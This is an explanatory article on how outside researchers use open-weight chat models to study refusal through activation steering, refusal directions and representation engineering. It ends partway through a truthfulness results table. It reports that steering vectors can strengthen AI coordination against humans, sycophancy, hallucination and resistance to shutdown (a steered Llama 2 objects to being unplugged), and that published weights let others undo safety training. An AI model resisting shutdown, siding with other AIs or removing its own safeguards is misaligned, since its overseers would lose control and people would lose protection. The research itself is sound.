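# Open-weight chat models and outside research on refusal directions and activation steering

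## What published weights let an outside researcher do

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Since 2023, Meta, Alibaba, Google and other companies have published the weights of chat models, which answer in dialogue and which their developers have usually trained to refuse harmful requests. With these weights, outside researchers could examine the numbers a model computes as it produces a refusal, and could change those numbers while the model ran. Researchers had already tried this on older models without chat training, using activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal numbers without changing its prompt or weights. With chat models, they could apply activation steering to refusal and search for a "refusal direction", a pattern in those numbers on which refusing seems to depend.

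### Inside the network

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the network keeps a list of numbers, and it passes the list up through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update from the token's own list and the lists of the tokens before it, then adds the update to what is already there. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. The running total, from the bottom of the stack to the top, is the residual stream. If $x_l$ is the activation that enters layer $l$ and $u_l$ is that layer's update, then

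$x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l$

After the last layer, the network turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

*Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its first Gemma models, gives 18 layers for the smaller model and 28 for the larger, with 2,048 and 3,072 numbers per token at each layer. A twenty-token prompt therefore produces about 737,000 numbers in the smaller model's residual stream, which a laptop can easily store.

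If the list held two numbers instead of 2,048, each activation could be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose a researcher runs a hundred English sentences and a hundred French ones through the network and plots the activation at the last token of each. The English dots gather at the lower left and the French dots at the upper right. An arrow from the middle of the English group to the middle of the French group is a direction. A new dot's position along the arrow is a fair guide to the language of its sentence, and moving a dot along the arrow may make the output more French. It may also have no effect, because later layers may not use the difference between the groups, so the researcher has to move the dot and check the output to find out.

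### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first, pre-training, as next-word prediction on a very large body of text (15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model). This produces a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In the second stage, post-training, the developer tunes the base model to follow instructions, first on example dialogues and then, in many cases, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as training on people's ratings of the model's outputs, and warns that the ratings can be inconsistent or systematically flawed.

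Chat models learn to refuse during this second stage. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the process at Meta. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe replies, then wrote a safe reply to each. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the team switched to RLHF. Annotators compared several of the model's replies to an adversarial prompt and chose the safest. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies for safety, and tuned the chat model to score well. Finally, the team put an instruction to be safe and responsible before adversarial prompts, collected the more cautious replies that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. When asked for a scam email, an early version of the model wrote one, while the later version declined and explained why.

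The same team also held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples while increasing the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose and average helpfulness stayed level. Meta's own reward models supplied both scores, so the result mostly confirms that training met its own objective. The false refusals are more informative. With all the safety data included, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it did so far more often on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Words like "bomb" could trigger a refusal, so whatever the model learned from safety training was responding partly to vocabulary.

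A chat model may not have been trained to refuse harmful requests. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) notes that Mistral released its 7B Instruct model without safety-specific tuning and acknowledged in the documentation that the model has no moderation mechanism. Some refusals also have purposes other than preventing harm. Google included examples of hedging and declining in Gemma's tuning data to reduce invented facts. A researcher studying the refusal of harmful requests therefore has to check what the developer trained the model to do.

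GPT-2 was no use for studying refusal, though OpenAI had published it in 2019 and researchers had long favored it for studying the insides of networks. OpenAI trained it to continue web text and never trained it to refuse. Given a harmful request, GPT-2 produces a plausible continuation, which may happen to be a refusal. It doesn't consistently decline harmful requests and grant harmless ones, so researchers have no such difference in behavior to trace to its internals. A researcher could fine-tune GPT-2 to refuse, but would then be studying a behavior they had added themselves to a weak model. Larger base models also lacked refusal training. Touvron and colleagues list BLOOM, the first Llama and Falcon as public releases that matched closed base models but could not replace tuned products such as ChatGPT. Others had by then turned some open base models into chat models, but Llama 2-Chat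 came with documented safety training and a matching base model for comparison.

### Three kinds of access

Most outside researchers use a commercial model through an API rather than working with downloaded weights. The API sends their text to the developer's servers and returns the reply. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the API, where the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them.

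| Access | What a researcher can observe | What a researcher can change | Repeating the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text through an API | Replies; sometimes token probabilities or a reasoning trace | The prompt and some sampling settings | Only while the developer serves that version |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, before and after tuning | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | Only while the developer keeps the base version and the tuned copy |
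| Downloaded weights | Every activation, score and gradient | Activations during a run; the weights themselves; the training objective | Indefinitely, from the same file |

Writers on AI auditing use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for a similar scale, but they do not fully agree on where fine-tuning belongs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes it in white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and reserves white-box access for those who can also choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The second classification suits the study of refusal better, because a customer who fine-tunes through an API can make a model refuse less or more but learns nothing directly about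 where in the network the change took place.

When a chat model answers a disguised harmful request, the text alone doesn't show whether the disguise kept any sign of harm out of the network's internal state, or whether the sign was there and the model still didn't refuse. These faults have different remedies. To help distinguish them, a researcher who has the weights can compare the model's activations on the disguised request with its activations on the same request made plainly.

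A refusal returned by an API also may not come from the model at all. Developers run separate classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs, and add hidden instructions to the prompt. Charnock and colleagues list the ability to switch off such classifiers as a privilege that a developer may or may not grant an evaluator. A downloaded model runs without these classifiers, so a refusal is the model's own response to the prompt the researcher wrote.

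Reading activations yields correlations. To test whether a pattern affects the reply, the researcher changes it mid-run, lets the remaining layers finish, and looks at the result. Gradients help the researcher choose what to change, because they measure how much a chosen output would shift if a given number in the network shifted slightly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which APIs alone do not provide. Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, publishes open models and so has an interest in this claim, but the table above supports it. Direct access to the parameters also lets others undo the model's safety training.

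Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and that evaluators of closed models often get only black-box access. They argue for deeper access, and some of the studies they rely on tested open-weight models, where anyone could try the deeper methods without asking permission.

A file of weights also stays the same. Dunivin (2026) notes in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* that researchers can archive trained parameters, evaluate them independently and run them locally. If a second group uses the same file, software and inputs, and always selects the highest-scoring token, it should get the same replies, apart from small rounding differences between machines. With an API, neither group can be sure that the model name still refers to the model used in the published experiment.

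### The base model as a comparison

Meta, Alibaba and Google published base and chat versions side by side, which turned out to be one of the more useful features of the releases. A chat model begins as a copy of its base model, so the two have the same layers and the same width, and a researcher can measure a direction found in one in the other. When a researcher runs the same text through both, any difference in their activations comes from post-training. The Gemma report cites letting outsiders study the effects of instruction tuning as a reason for publishing both.

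Comparing a base model with its chat version can help show how much of what underlies refusal existed before safety training. A base model is trained on plenty of text about crime and cruelty, so it may separate harmful requests from harmless ones before it is taught to decline. Safety training would then only need to connect that existing distinction to a new reply. If the base model shows no such separation, safety training must have created it.

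Differences between a base model and its chat version are hard to attribute to a single cause. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and the Gemma report warns that a tuned model will very likely write worse without them. The base model was not trained on this format, so a researcher comparing the two must either give the base model an unfamiliar format or remove the format from the chat model. Post-training also changes instruction following, tone and caution together. Touvron and colleagues could compare an early supervised version of Llama 2-Chat with the version from the fifth round of RLHF, but the public received only the base model and the finished chat model.

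### What open weights leave out

Developers of most public models also withhold the training code and datasets, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for these models. Meta's Llama releases, for example, include code for running the model but not for training it, and carry a restrictive license. According to Dunivin, developers also commonly withhold filtering procedures and documentation.

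Missing training materials limit what outsiders can learn about refusal. Without the training data, they cannot trace a refusal to the examples that produced it, or check whether the harmful prompts in a test set were also used in safety training. Without intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they cannot see when the behavior appeared. Without both the code and the data, they cannot rerun the training with one ingredient changed, which would be the most direct test of where a refusal comes from. They can repeat an experiment on the finished model, but this shows much less than repeating the training, which Tse and colleagues concede open weights alone do not permit. A few developers publish more, including the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that releases data, code and checkpoints with its OLMo models.

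An evaluator under contract may have access to models that someone who downloads the weights does not. Charnock and colleagues' scheme includes checkpoints from different stages of training and "helpful-only" versions without harmlessness training. A developer can provide both through an ordinary text interface. A series of checkpoints behind an API could be more useful than one set of weights for studying how refusal develops.

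### The releases, and who publishes open models now

The models that matter most for the early research appeared within about a year.

| Family (publisher) | Release | Billions of parameters | Memory for the weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 14, 26, 140 GB |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | September 2023 | 7, 14 | 14, 28 GB |
| Yi (01.AI) | November 2023 | 6, 34 | 12, 68 GB |
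| Gemma (Google) | February 2024 | 2, 7 | 5, 17 GB |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 8, 70 | 16, 140 GB |

Each family came in base and chat versions. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 but did not release it because it had not had time to test it for dangerous behavior. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) announced both Qwen sizes together, and 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, followed with Yi. In July 2024 Meta updated Llama 3 to version 3.1 and added a 405-billion-parameter model.

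The memory column assumes 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a billion parameters take two gigabytes. Gemma "7B" has 8.5 billion parameters and therefore takes 17 GB. A high-end consumer graphics card with 24 GB can hold any of the models labeled 8B or smaller, with some room for activations. The 80 GB data-center card on which Meta trained Llama 2 can also hold the 13-, 14- and 34-billion models, though the 34-billion model leaves little spare memory. A 70-billion model needs two such cards or a compressed copy, and computing gradients takes more memory at every size. Reading activations still takes far less computing power than training. Meta used 184,320 hours of processor time to pre-train the smallest Llama 2, but a researcher can read its activations with one card.

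By 2026 the main source of open-weight models had shifted to China. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles, using text classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. Among papers from January to June 2026 that used a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% Llama, 3.0% DeepSeek (from the Chinese company of that name) and 1.9% Gemma. Among papers that used several families, 62.1% included Qwen and 41.3% included Llama, down from 58.7% for Llama in 2024. These counts cover every field of science and do not separate out research on model internals, where the choice of models may differ.

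Download figures also suggest that the most widely circulated open models are mostly small enough for a researcher to inspect and modify on a single GPU. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters account for a third of all the downloads in the report, and models under 10 billion for about three quarters. The report also found that Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and reached 942 million by March 2026, against 476 million for Llama. Automated systems inflate these totals, especially for small models, so they are a poor measure of how many people use a model.

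## Steering vectors: changing behavior by adding to the activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs, in order to change what it writes. It has as many entries as an activation has. If $x$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $v$ is the steering vector, the remaining layers receive

$x' = x + \alpha v$

in place of $x$. The researcher picks α, the strength. A larger α pushes harder, a negative α pushes the opposite way, and at zero the model runs as usual.

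A prompt also changes the activations, but the researcher has to find words that have the right effect. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, point out that a prompt either contains a token or does not, while α can take any value. Fine-tuning changes the weights and requires gradients, but it can do more. Turner and colleagues doubt that steering could teach a model a new skill.

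A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as its language, from an activation. It doesn't change the activation, so unlike steering, it cannot show whether the later layers use that information.

Steering saves little memory compared with a prompt. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that, for a typical 7-billion-parameter model with a context of 4,096 tokens, a steering vector adds about 0.02% to the memory that the context takes up, and a 100-token instruction adds about 2.5%.

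### Building and adding the vector

The usual method has four steps.

1. Choose contrastive pairs, which are inputs that differ in one property. For formality, a pair might be "Could you kindly send the file?" and "send me the file pls".
2. Run each input through the model and record its activation at one layer and one token position, often the last.
3. Average the activations of the formal inputs, average those of the casual inputs, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the difference in means.
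4. Run the model on a new prompt, add α times this vector at the chosen layer and token positions, and let the remaining layers finish.

With $n$ pairs, where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations of the formal and casual inputs in pair $i$, the third step is

$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$

No step involves training. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token positions and α, usually by trial.

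### A worked example

Suppose a network's activations hold only two numbers. The first is higher for formal text, and the second is higher for text about trains. Three pairs of sentences give these activations:

| Pair | Formal | Casual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, −1) |
| Mean | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |

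The steering vector is (2, 0). Pair 2 alone would have given (3, 1), which makes text more formal but also pushes it toward trains. Pair 3 has the opposite error, so the two cancel in the average.

A user now sends a casual message about a late train, and its activation is (1, 3). Language models commonly rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer uses it, so suppose this network rescales it to length 1. Suppose also that the reply is formal if the first rescaled number exceeds 0.5, and stays on topic if the second exceeds 0.3.

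| α | x + αv | Rescaled | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3) | (−0.32, 0.95) | Casual, about the train |
| 0 | (1, 3) | (0.32, 0.95) | Casual, about the train |
| 0.25 | (1.5, 3) | (0.45, 0.89) | Casual, about the train |
| 1 | (3, 3) | (0.71, 0.71) | Formal, about the train |
| 10 | (21, 3) | (0.99, 0.14) | Formal, but no longer about the train |

When α is 0.25, the activation moves too little to change the reply. When α is 10, the second number is still 3, but rescaling makes it too small to keep the reply on the subject. Real activations carry far more than a subject, including much of what keeps the sentence grammatical, so a large α can also turn the output into nonsense.

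Experiments on real models show much the same pattern. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025), a study of many behaviors, reports results for steering strengths from 1 to 20. The intended trait grew stronger at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Researchers therefore tend to look for the strongest effect that leaves the text readable. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one such search, which starts with whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, discards any setting with an average coherence score below 75, and then tries steps of 0.1 around the best remaining setting.

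A model can respond differently when steered in opposite directions along the same vector. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes steering a model's prose between calm and stormy weather by adding vectors 5% to 50% as large as the model's own activations. It was easy to move the prose from calm to stormy and harder to move it back. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's text became incoherent at lower steering strengths when the vector amplified a personality trait than when it suppressed one.

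The formula also adds the same amount for every prompt. In the example, a message that is already formal, with activation (3, 3), would still move to (5, 3) at α = 1. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, consider this one of the method's major limitations, because the same α produces different amounts of the behavior on different prompts.

### Activation Addition: one pair of prompts

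Turner and colleagues called their method Activation Addition and developed it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Other researchers had already found steering vectors by running a separate optimization for each one. Activation Addition needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher pads the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, records the activations for both at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other, token by token. This gives one vector per token. The researcher multiplies these vectors by α and adds them to the activations at the first few tokens of the user's prompt.

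GPT-2 XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love-minus-hate vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector made from "Love" and a blank prompt failed on the same sentence, but the team tried it at a different layer and strength from those it found best for the love-minus-hate vector.

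The team measured the effect more carefully with a vector for weddings. It worked best at the sixth layer, where over 90% of the model's continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect was already present at the first layer and weakened after the sixth. The vector barely changed the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector affects the model's predictions differently from adding the word "weddings" to the prompt. They compared the two using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Both lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings, by 12.5% for the vector and 11% for the word. On other sentences, the word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. In a second test, the team took the difference between the model's representations of "Anger"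 and "Calm" before the first layer had processed either word, and added it at layer 20. This made the text hardly any angrier, whereas the vector recorded at layer 20 did make it angry, so most of that vector's effect came from what the earlier layers had computed.

At α = 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times the size of the prompt's own activations, yet GPT-2 XL still wrote fluent, if abusive, English. It probably helped that the vector was added to only the first few tokens. With the wedding vector at α = 100, the sentences broke down. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that text from Gemma 2 2B became less fluent and more repetitive as the share of steered tokens rose, which supports the idea that the number of steered tokens matters.

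The team tried pairs until they worked to produce the paper's most striking examples, and printed the most compelling of three continuations for each, as the paper discloses. When the team repeated the examples on the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, three of the vectors failed, including the one for anger.

The October 2024 version of the paper adds standard benchmarks on newer models, with mixed results. On Llama 3 8B, the love-minus-hate vector lowered the average toxicity score only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering worked better on film reviews, where the model continued negative reviews positively 67% of the time, up from 42%, though the continuations were less relevant to the reviews.

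### Contrastive Activation Addition: hundreds of pairs and a chat model

In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, applied the idea to Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Some papers cite the work under the name Nina Rimsky, which the first author used at the time. The team considered vectors from a single pair unreliable across behaviors and prompts, so they used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each behavior to average out the noise.

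Each pair consists of two copies of one multiple-choice question. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and offers a yes and a no. The first copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, and the second ends with the other letter, so the copies differ in a single token. The researchers recorded the activation at that letter, averaged the difference between the two copies over all the pairs, and scaled the vectors for the different behaviors to the same size. When the model answered a new question, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

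They tested seven behaviors:

- AI coordination, or siding with other AI systems over humans;
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and change;
- hallucination, or making up facts;
- myopic reward, or preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later;
- survival instinct;
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear;
- refusal.

To choose a layer, the team tried all of them. Layer 13 and its neighbors had the largest effect in the 7-billion model, and layer 14 or 15 usually did in the 13-billion model. The researchers then tested each vector on 50 new questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the score is the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behavior. In the free-text test, the model saw only the question, and GPT-4 rated its written reply from 0 to 10. The results for the 7-billion model are:

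| Behavior | Multiple choice at α = −1 / 0 / +1 | Free text at α = −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
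| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

A high score in the survival row means a weak survival instinct, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to give the highest score to a model comfortable with being shut down. In the paper's sample replies, the model accepts being unplugged when the researchers add the vector and objects when they subtract it.

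In multiple-choice tests by Panickssery and colleagues, subtracting the vector lowered the scores for all seven behaviors, but adding it raised only five, and sycophancy fell from 0.69 to 0.62. They nonetheless conclude that the method steers all seven consistently on multiple choice. In free text, adding the vector raised every score except refusal, though some gains were slight. Sycophancy, for example, rose from 0.58 to 1.26 on a scale of 10. Myopic reward was the clearest success, going from 0.20 to 4.38 between the two settings. Larger values of α made the text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the team kept to a narrow range.

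The team also checked whether steering made the 13-billion-parameter model less capable, using a general-knowledge test they had rewritten as two-choice questions. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With the vectors, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which the team considered no significant change. But guessing would give 0.5, so at 0.57 the model had lost nearly half of its lead over chance.

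In a further experiment, the researchers built vectors from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and added them to the activations of its chat version. The vectors still had a substantial effect, especially between layers 10 and 15, so at least some of what they act on must have existed before Meta's post-training.

### Compared with system prompts and fine-tuning

A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Panickssery and colleagues wrote one to encourage each behavior and another to discourage it, and tested them on the 13-billion-parameter model with multiple-choice questions. Of the seven behaviors, the encouraging prompt alone scored higher than the vector alone on three (myopic reward, sycophancy and refusal), and the vector scored higher on the other four. Adding the vector to the prompt raised the score further on five. For corrigibility,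 the score was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with the prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both.

The prompts were only about a sentence long, and some were odd. For example, the system prompt meant to encourage hallucination told the model that it hallucinates a lot. The paper acknowledges that better prompts might have had a larger effect, but argues that steering has the advantage of not requiring a search for good prompts. However, steering still requires a search for the right layer and strength.

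The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions, training it to choose one letter or the other. This took about ten minutes on two graphics cards, while making a vector took less than five minutes on one. In free text, the model trained to show the behavior scored higher than the steered model on five of the seven behaviors, often by a wide margin, such as 6.49 to 4.70 on corrigibility. Steering the fine-tuned models moved the scores further in both directions for three behaviors.

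Steering did better on myopic reward and sycophancy. The model fine-tuned to be sycophantic scored 0.00 on free text, which the paper presents as a failure of fine-tuning to carry over from multiple choice. But that model also picked the sycophantic letter on only 44% of the new multiple-choice questions. It had not learned the behavior, so its free-text score is weak evidence about what carries over.

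In *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, Turner (2024) had publicly made the stronger claim that adding a sycophancy vector outperformed both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes examples of the desired behavior. Commenters objected that the examples meant to reduce sycophancy had, if anything, increased it, which suggested a poor choice of prompts. One of the team's researchers agreed that the prompts needed more care, and added that every experiment had also used a system prompt telling the model to be honest. Fine-tuning and steering had both brought sycophancy down to about zero, so the test could not show whether adding steering to fine-tuning reduces sycophancy further. Turner offered to repeat the test with harder questions.

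### The weak result on refusal

The refusal vector worked well on multiple-choice questions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of the refusing answer was 0.42 with the vector subtracted, 0.74 without it and 0.89 with it added. The vector had no measurable effect on how strongly the model refused in free text, where the ratings for the same three settings were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62.

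The vector did track something about refusal in written text. The team compared it with the activations at each token of a reply that declined to help hack an Instagram account. Activations at phrases such as "I cannot help" lined up with the vector, while those at the words describing the hacking pointed the other way. At twice the strength, the vector also changed at least one written reply. When asked for its favorite planet, the model named Earth with the vector subtracted. With the vector added, it replied that it had no personal preferences, which is closer to hedging than to refusing.

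The fine-tuning results suggest that the problem was the questions. Training on them taught the model to choose the refusing letter, or to avoid it, almost every time, but the two fine-tuned models' free-text ratings differed by only one point (5.34 and 4.34). For corrigibility, the same procedure produced ratings of 6.49 and 1.60. So with the refusal questions, neither method had much effect on written replies, perhaps because picking a letter for a refusal someone else has written is a different task from starting one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, later computed a vector without multiple-choice questions, by taking the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding that vector made chat models refuse harmless requests in free text, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

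## Representation engineering: reading and controlling concepts from the top down

The two steering methods described so far were mainly ways of changing what a model writes. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out a broader program in *Representation Engineering*, which appeared in October 2023, between the papers that introduced those methods. They wanted to find how a model represents concepts such as truth and harm, and to use those representations to monitor the model as well as change its behavior. A representation here is a pattern across many of the numbers in an activation. They called finding such a pattern *representation reading* and altering it *representation control*.

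Later surveys kept this division between reading and control. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes them as two distinct steps, and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) records separately how each method identifies a concept and how it intervenes.

### Two views of the brain, and the case against circuits alone

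Much earlier research on the internals of neural networks was in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a network down into circuits. A circuit is a set of neurons or features whose connections carry out an identifiable task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Zou and colleagues call this approach bottom-up and their own top-down, terms they borrow from neuroscience.

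The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thought the way he explained reflexes, by the connections between particular neurons. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. To explain how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, a Sherringtonian would trace the signal from neurons that respond to motion to neurons that add up the evidence. A Hopfieldian would treat the activity of the whole population as one point in a space and follow that point as it moves toward "left" or "right". Neuroscientists have not settled on either view. A CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), brought together researchers who hoped to combine them.

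Zou and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on circuits alone. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work. Complex systems also have properties that are hard to see in their parts, which is why programmers rarely choose to understand a program from its machine instructions, though in principle they could. Changing one small part can also have diffuse effects elsewhere, so individual parts are a poor place to intervene.

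"Representation Engineering" argues that circuits probably cannot fully explain a network, even in principle. It cites experiments in which image networks kept working after researchers removed entire layers, and similar findings in language models. These results count against an account in which every part has one indispensable job. But a circuit with backup parts would also survive the loss of a layer, and researchers could map the backups too. The paper's analogy with the brain is also limited, because neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, while anyone with a model's weights has every connection.

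The paper's appendix calls for both top-down and bottom-up research. The paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, later criticized the bottom-up program itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), a month after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more bottom-up work.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

The team's basic reading method is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), named by analogy with brain scans. It has three steps.

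1. **Design the stimulus and task.** The researcher collects short texts that vary in the concept and puts each into a template. For truthfulness, the template asks the model to consider how truthful an answer is, gives a question and an answer, and breaks off at "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model's next token would have to be a judgment, so the activation at that point should carry information about truthfulness.
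2. **Collect the activations.** The researcher runs every filled-in template through the model and records the activation at a chosen token, by default the last.
3. **Fit a linear model.** The researcher pairs up the activations, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and looks for a single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the differences. The team calls this direction the reading vector. To score a new text with activation $x$, the researcher computes the dot product $x \cdot v$, which measures how far the activation lies along the reading vector $v$.

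Between 5 and 128 stimuli are typically enough. Accuracy on one task fell sharply when the team fed in the texts without the template.

Accuracy also depends on which token is read. In one test of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model, the prompt included a user's guess, picked at random, about how truthful an answer was. Accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9% when reading at the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% when reading at the middle of the word "truthfulness" in the template.

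This procedure is for concepts, which are properties a text can have more or less of, such as truth, probability or utility (how good a situation is for the person in it). The team uses a separate procedure for functions, which are things the model does, such as lying or following instructions, because the researcher has to get the model to do them. The template for honesty tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one run and a dishonest person in another, and follows both instructions with the same statement. The researcher then records activations at every token of the reply, because the model has to keep up the behavior throughout.

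The team studied functions in chat models because many functions emerge from instruction tuning. A base model told to pretend to be dishonest may just continue the text, and its honest and dishonest runs might then differ in little besides the wording of the prompt. Reading a concept doesn't require a model that follows instructions, and the team also read truthfulness in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. Accuracy often declined in the base model's later layers but held up through almost all the middle and late layers of the chat version.

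### Principal component analysis and the difference in means

To find the reading vector, the team mostly used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. On a scatter plot of people's heights and weights, this would be the long axis of the cloud. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the differences between paired activations, shifted so that their average is zero, the first principal component is the vector $w$ of length 1 that maximizes

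$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_i)^2$

A difference in means requires labels, because the researcher has to know which text in each pair is true to subtract in the same order every time. With PCA, the researcher can subtract in random order, so that some differences run from false to true and others from true to false, and PCA still finds the line along which they spread. Because PCA needs no labels, the team could describe LAT as unsupervised, although LAT still used some labeled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the line meant "true".

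The price is that PCA finds whatever varies most, which may not be the concept. Suppose activations hold two numbers, one for truth and one for the length of the answer, and four pairs give these differences:

| Pair | True minus false | With the order swapped in every second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (−2, −4) |
| 3 | (2, −5) | (2, −5) |
| 4 | (2, −4) | (−2, 4) |

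The differences in length cancel, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which contains only truth. PCA works on the last column, whose average is already zero. Without the swaps, subtracting the average would erase the constant 2 that represents truth. The squares add up to 16 for truth and 82 for length, so the first principal component is (0, 1), and the reading vector measures length. If the lengths in each pair had differed by at most 1, PCA would have picked out truth. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend pairs that are alike except in the concept. They also report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, when the sampled texts happened to share a superficial feature that PCA picked up.

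The team compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, using pairs of everyday scenarios and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier from labeled examples, gave the direction that best identified the happier scenario, but steering along it had the least effect on the model's output, changing it little or not at all. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" worked well for reading utility and for steering, but removing it barely lowered the model's accuracy. PCA did well at reading, steering and removal, and the difference in means did best overall.

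### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues tested truthfulness on its multiple-choice form, MC1. According to Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, each MC1 question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, and the answer to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. Zou and colleagues compared this standard score with the results of asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words and of reading truthfulness with LAT. They took the stimuli for LAT from three sources, including a handful of questions and answers that the 13-billion-parameter model had written.

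| Llama 2-Chat | Standard score | Rating in words | LAT, range over the three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

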